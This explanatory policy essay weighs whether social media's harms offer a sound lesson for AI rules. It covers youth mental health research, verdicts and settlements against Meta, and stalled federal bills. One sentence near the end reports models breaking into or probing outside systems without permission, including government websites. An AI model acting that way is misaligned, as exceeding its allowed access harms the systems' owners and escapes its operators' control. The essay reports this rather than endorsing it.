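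State law makes it harder to tell whether the commitments still apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. These requirements overlap with the commitment on public reports and, to a lesser extent, with some of the others. But the act doesn't require companies to research bias or use AI to fight climate change, so it's hard to argue that it replaces all eight commitments. A company that wanted to be free of them could also cite the European Union's AI Act, since the clause that ends the commitments once regulation covers the same issues isn't explicitly limited to American rules.

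No court or agency is responsible for deciding whether the commitments have expired, and a company faces no penalty under them for deciding that they have. The answer matters mainly if a company still tells the public that it follows the commitments, because the FTC could then, at least in theory, hold it to that claim.

The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could settle the matter. Warner has said he will keep pushing his bill, and if Senate leaders supported it, they could schedule a vote instead of relying on unanimous consent. Trump could still veto it, and he has said he will not support "guardrails". A compromise might look like the Senate draft from September, with federal duties for companies in exchange for an end to state AI laws. But a broad, weak federal law could override California's rules and give companies their best argument yet that the 2023 commitments have expired.

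## Whether social media's harms are a sound lesson for AI

Biden said that social media had done harm and that the right safeguards were missing. He used this to introduce promises about AI, implying that AI would also do harm unless safeguards came early. Researchers have spent years studying whether social media is harmful and still disagree. There is much less evidence on whether the safeguards Biden wanted would have prevented harm.

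### Did social media harm young people?

Two months before the speech, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023). He wrote that nobody could yet conclude social media was safe enough for children and adolescents, and that there were signs of "a profound risk of harm". In one study he cited, which followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, those who spent more than three hours a day on social media faced about twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. He also described benefits, such as support for isolated teenagers, and called for more research. Biden quoted the "profound risk" phrase in October 2023 without Murthy's caution, saying that social media made more addictive by AI was "causing" that risk.

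That December, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023). It concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population, though it saw ways the platforms could hurt or help individuals. This is compatible with Murthy's view that social media had not been shown to be safe, because a lack of proof of population-wide harm does not establish safety.

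Much of the disagreement comes from surveys that record how much teenagers use technology and how they feel. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied that this average mixed social media with television and boys with girls. Haidt puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. That share is several times larger, but nearly all of the variation would still come from other causes.

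A correlation also can't show what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both the unhappiness and the heavier use. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. Cheng and colleagues (2025), at the University of Manchester, followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms. Both studies relied on children's own reports, and neither could rule out the effect of other changes in a child's life at the same time.

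Economists have found better ways to isolate cause and effect, mostly with adults. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare students whose colleges had just gained access with students whose colleges had not. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. Allcott and colleagues tested the reverse by paying people to stop using social media. Four weeks off Facebook in 2018 improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, published in 2025, six weeks off improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under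 25.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist skeptical of the harm, pooled 27 experiments in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* (2024) and found an average effect of 0.088, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had combined breaks of several weeks with breaks of a day or so, when people may feel worse because they miss their phones. Ferguson's average is almost identical to the effects that other researchers count as evidence of harm, so the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about how certain it is and whether it matters.

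Even a small effect could matter quite a lot. If one teenager in ten has a score bad enough to count as depression, scores follow a normal distribution, and social media worsens everyone's score by 0.085 standard deviations, the share who count as depressed rises from 10% to about 11.6%. No individual would notice the shift, but among ten million teenagers it would mean about 160,000 more cases. But nobody has shown that an effect on college students in 2005 applies to 13-year-olds today, and an effect this small could not explain most of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s.

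Studies that pay individuals to quit also miss any harm that depends on everyone else being online. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted about $59 to leave alone, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their college to leave together. This suggests that many people use the app partly because others do. The study doesn't measure mental health, but it is a decent argument that some problems with social media need a collective solution.

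Biden had reasonable support for saying that social media had done harm, since most of the best experiments support that claim. His April statement, which named mental health and hopelessness "especially among young people", went further than the evidence, because the strongest studies are of adults and the effects are small.

### What juries and judges decided

Courts have been less hesitant than researchers to blame social media for harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in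 July.

The woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, partly to get around Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Thousands of similar cases are pending, so the verdict matters well beyond the $6 million. But the jury decided only what had happened to one person who already had mental health problems, so its verdict can't settle whether social media harms teenagers on average.

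The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August a judge added $567 million for a teen mental health fund and ordered changes to the apps (KSL, *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*). The combined $942 million is less than Meta's average weekly profit in 2025, when it made about $60 billion (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

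The largest child safety case ended without a verdict. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and eight days later the company settled with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion, plus roughly $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent limits. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) reports that the company agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, a setting only a parent can change, and to block their access between midnight and 6 a.m.

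These are the kind of safeguards Biden's line seemed to call for, although the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and raw data, and Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. This is much stronger than the voluntary auditing in the 2026 accord. However, the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see them.

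In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) describes the extra $5 billion in the Meta settlement as a bounty for state officials who impose Meta's rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. TikTok then reached a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle.

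Another judgment against Meta is bigger but less relevant to Biden's argument. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and content moderation. A jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. The judge reduced the total from $219 billion. The case concerned deception, so the $25 billion doesn't measure damage to young people's minds.

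### Biden's three requests to Congress

When Biden spoke, a 1998 US law already required websites to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, but it did not cover teenagers. Biden wanted strict limits on personal data, a ban on targeted advertising to children, and a requirement that companies put health and safety first.

Congress came closest to meeting Biden's requests in July 2024, when the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included a ban on targeted advertising to children and teenagers. The package also contained the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The House never voted on it. A general privacy bill stalled the same summer, and the country still had no federal data privacy law in late November 2026 (Haven, 2026, *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat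 Congress's Tech Governance Failures*). Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, but that wasn't one of Biden's requests.

Both chambers tried again in 2026. In June the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act by 267 to 117. The bill would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, privacy protections for minors, and parental controls that extend to AI chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA in August. Sen. Richard Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Sen. Rand Paul objected. By October members of both chambers were calling the duty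 of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

These bills face objections over free speech and privacy as well as money. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the First Amendment doesn't let the government redesign the places where people speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that platforms would have to collect identity documents or face scans to work out who is a teenager. A law meant to protect children's privacy could therefore lead companies to gather more data about everyone.

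Federal regulators and the states went further than Congress. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalized a rule requiring companies to get separate parental consent before sharing the data of children under 13 for targeted advertising. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and Maryland's law bans targeted advertising to anyone under 18. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California that month barred platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features the state considers addictive.

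The Constitution limits what states can mandate, though. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of an earlier California law on addictive feeds stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden "like" counts from minors by default. Meta accepted that measure in its settlement a year later. This illustrates a concern some observers raise in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), that the attorneys general won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny as laws.

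Europe offers a rough test of Biden's first two requests. The European Union has had strict data protection rules since 2018, and its Digital Services Act stopped platforms from using minors' personal data to target advertising at them. Yet in September 2026 the European Commission proposed a minimum age of 15 for social networking and video-sharing accounts, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Australia had already barred under-16s from holding accounts in December 2025. European regulators have enforced their privacy rules slowly, so the test is imperfect, but officials there clearly don't think limits on data and advertising solved the problem. Biden's requests on data and advertising probably would not have prevented much of the harm he described. His third request addressed that harm more directly, but it was much vaguer.

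### How far AI resembles social media

Biden's October 2023 claim that AI uses teenagers' data to make social media more addictive has some support. For three months around the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting adults with chronological ones, and these users spent much less time on both platforms. Time spent isn't the same as addiction, but the AI systems that rank those feeds evidently hold people's attention.

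If Biden was right, AI was already part of what went wrong with social media, and his requests about data, which looked out of place in a speech on AI, would have restricted one kind of AI. But the companies were in the Roosevelt Room because of generative AI, and evidence about feeds doesn't necessarily apply to chatbots.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, made the most useful case that social media's harms are a sound lesson for AI in *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI that we made with social media* (2024). They expected AI to share five features that made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. For instance, a chatbot could slip a paid recommendation into friendly advice, and users might tell it things they would never post.

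Their warning about advertising has held up well. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertising in December 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. The concern about monopoly fits AI less well so far, because several companies compete at the frontier and anyone can download capable open-weight models.

The best argument against the comparison is that rules written at the height of a panic may address the wrong problem. Grady and Castro (2023) of the Center for Data Innovation argue in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that fears about new technologies tend to run ahead of the evidence and fade as people become familiar with them. In 2006, for example, the House voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites, mainly to protect children from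 sexual predators. The bill died in the Senate. It would have counted as an early safeguard, but it had nothing to do with ranked feeds, which hardly existed yet.

Early rules can also do harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimates that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones entering it. Regulators may have wanted some of those apps gone, but probably not all of them.

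In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it will do. Biden mentioned the harm of acting too late, but not the risk of making rules based on wrong guesses. A sensible response is to favor early rules that produce information, such as testing and reporting requirements, over rules that fix a design. The 2023 commitments leaned toward testing and reporting.

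AI companies also differ from social media companies in how they make money and in how the law treats them. They earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers, and a subscriber who chats all night costs more to serve, so they have had less reason than Facebook to maximize time on the app, though advertising gives them more. The two legislators who wrote Section 230 have said its liability protection doesn't cover what a chatbot itself produces. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Families suing social media companies waited much longer to get that far.

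The risks behind the most detailed of the 2023 commitments have even less in common with those of social media. In September 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites, according to Lau and colleagues. The case for early safeguards against hacking or weapons is that one failure could quickly do serious damage. Social media's harms built up slowly across millions of users, so they are a poor guide to what those safeguards should be.

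Social media's harms are a better guide to AI companions, where the users, and sometimes the companies, are the same. AI companions raise the same problem of cause and effect. If people who treat a chatbot as a friend are lonelier than others, the chatbot may be making them lonely, or lonely people may be turning to chatbots.

Experiments haven't settled the question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversations for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, so the result doesn't establish that heavier use caused the loneliness. Lawmakers have acted anyway. California's Adam's Law, also from September 2026, requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits.

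### Whether Congress has learned anything

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, thinks the clearest parallel is in Congress. Haven argues that both parties have long tended to "cave to the tech industry", swayed by its money and its warnings about lost innovation. In 2018 the public learned that Facebook had let the firm Cambridge Analytica harvest data on up to 87 million users. Congress held hearings, at which Mark Zuckerberg testified, but passed no privacy law. In 2023 Senate leaders invited AI executives and researchers, including Haven, to a series of forums. These led to a 2024 "roadmap" that advised committees to consider various concerns.

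This fits the record well and is a more practical lesson than Biden's, because it concerns how safeguards fail to be adopted. But Haven advocates regulation, and industry pressure isn't the whole explanation. The 91 to 3 vote in 2024 shows that the Senate will sometimes defy the industry, and free speech groups have opposed the children's bills for their own reasons.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In an NBC exit poll for the November election, most voters described AI and data centers as a major influence on how they voted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.
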